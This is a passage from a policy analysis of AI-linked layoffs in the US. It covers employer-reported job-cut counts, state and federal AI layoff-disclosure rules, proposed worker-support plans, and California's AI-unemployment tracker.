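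Employers give a different answer in a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These made up 21% of the cuts in the count, but under 1% of all American layoffs and discharges, if those continued at June's rate of 1.8 million a month.

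Neither answer is reliable. A company may tell investors that AI explains its cuts because that sounds better than admitting it hired too many people. Giving the same explanation on a government form brings bad publicity and no benefit. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. Whatever the reason, a programme that had used New York's form to decide who qualified would have helped nobody. If ticking the box brought workers extra aid at no cost to the employer, many more companies might tick it, and the figures would then overstate job losses from AI.

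Other states are still adding such questions. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, applies from July 2027 when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). That test is narrower than New York's, which requires only that technology contributed. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and possible penalties, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties, size thresholds and 60-day notice period unchanged.

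New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require annual reports on how AI affects hiring and business practices. It would cover businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Annual reports would arrive too late to serve as warnings, but they could reveal jobs that companies had stopped filling, which layoff notices don't show.

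Under the proposed AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, employers, including federal agencies, would have to send the Department of Labor reports on layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December. These reports would be more useful if the department could compare them with payroll records and with what similar employers did, instead of relying on each company's explanation.

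### What current proposals would release

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of AI job losses should not stop legislators from passing measures that can help workers now. In March, Equitable Growth (2026) had called for combining income support with help finding new work, and for supporting hard-hit places even if AI losses turn out to be less concentrated than past ones. It also wanted better data on where displacement is happening. Under this approach, a warning would mainly direct existing help.

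Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) includes income support that a worker might need several times in a career, with extra adjustment help for people in hard-hit industries and regions. The extra help would go to workers according to where losses fall, which officials can measure. Brookings would also slow some automation and steer workers towards less vulnerable jobs. Robert Litan, who co-wrote the 2005 wage insurance plan, sets out a costed scheme for workers hit by AI disruption in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

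Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* has a more explicit trigger, since it would expand support automatically when layoffs spike. It would also guarantee a national minimum unemployment benefit and add federal wage insurance aimed at mid- and late-career workers. A layoff trigger would respond to a wave of office closures, but it would miss the slowdown in hiring, which has caused most of the visible harm so far. A trigger that also used the rate at which unemployed people find jobs would detect more of that slowdown.

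GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* proposes combining faster data collection with response plans that governments prepare in advance. This approach suits expensive measures such as training, where an automatic rule could waste a lot of money. Officials could agree on courses, providers and budgets beforehand and still examine the evidence before spending anything.

California has the most detailed signal, but no help starts automatically when the signal rises. The California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) says the tracker will show where people may most need job-search help, retraining or advice on health coverage. Benjamin Hyman, who helped build it, said in Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* that its findings are "not a call for any particular policy response".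 That caution makes sense for long retraining courses but is harder to justify for a job-search meeting that costs a few hundred dollars. The state has also granted nearly $750,000 for an AI strategy covering its 45 local workforce boards, or less than $17,000 per board. For now, laid-off workers can draw up to 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment benefits, regardless of the tracker's readings.
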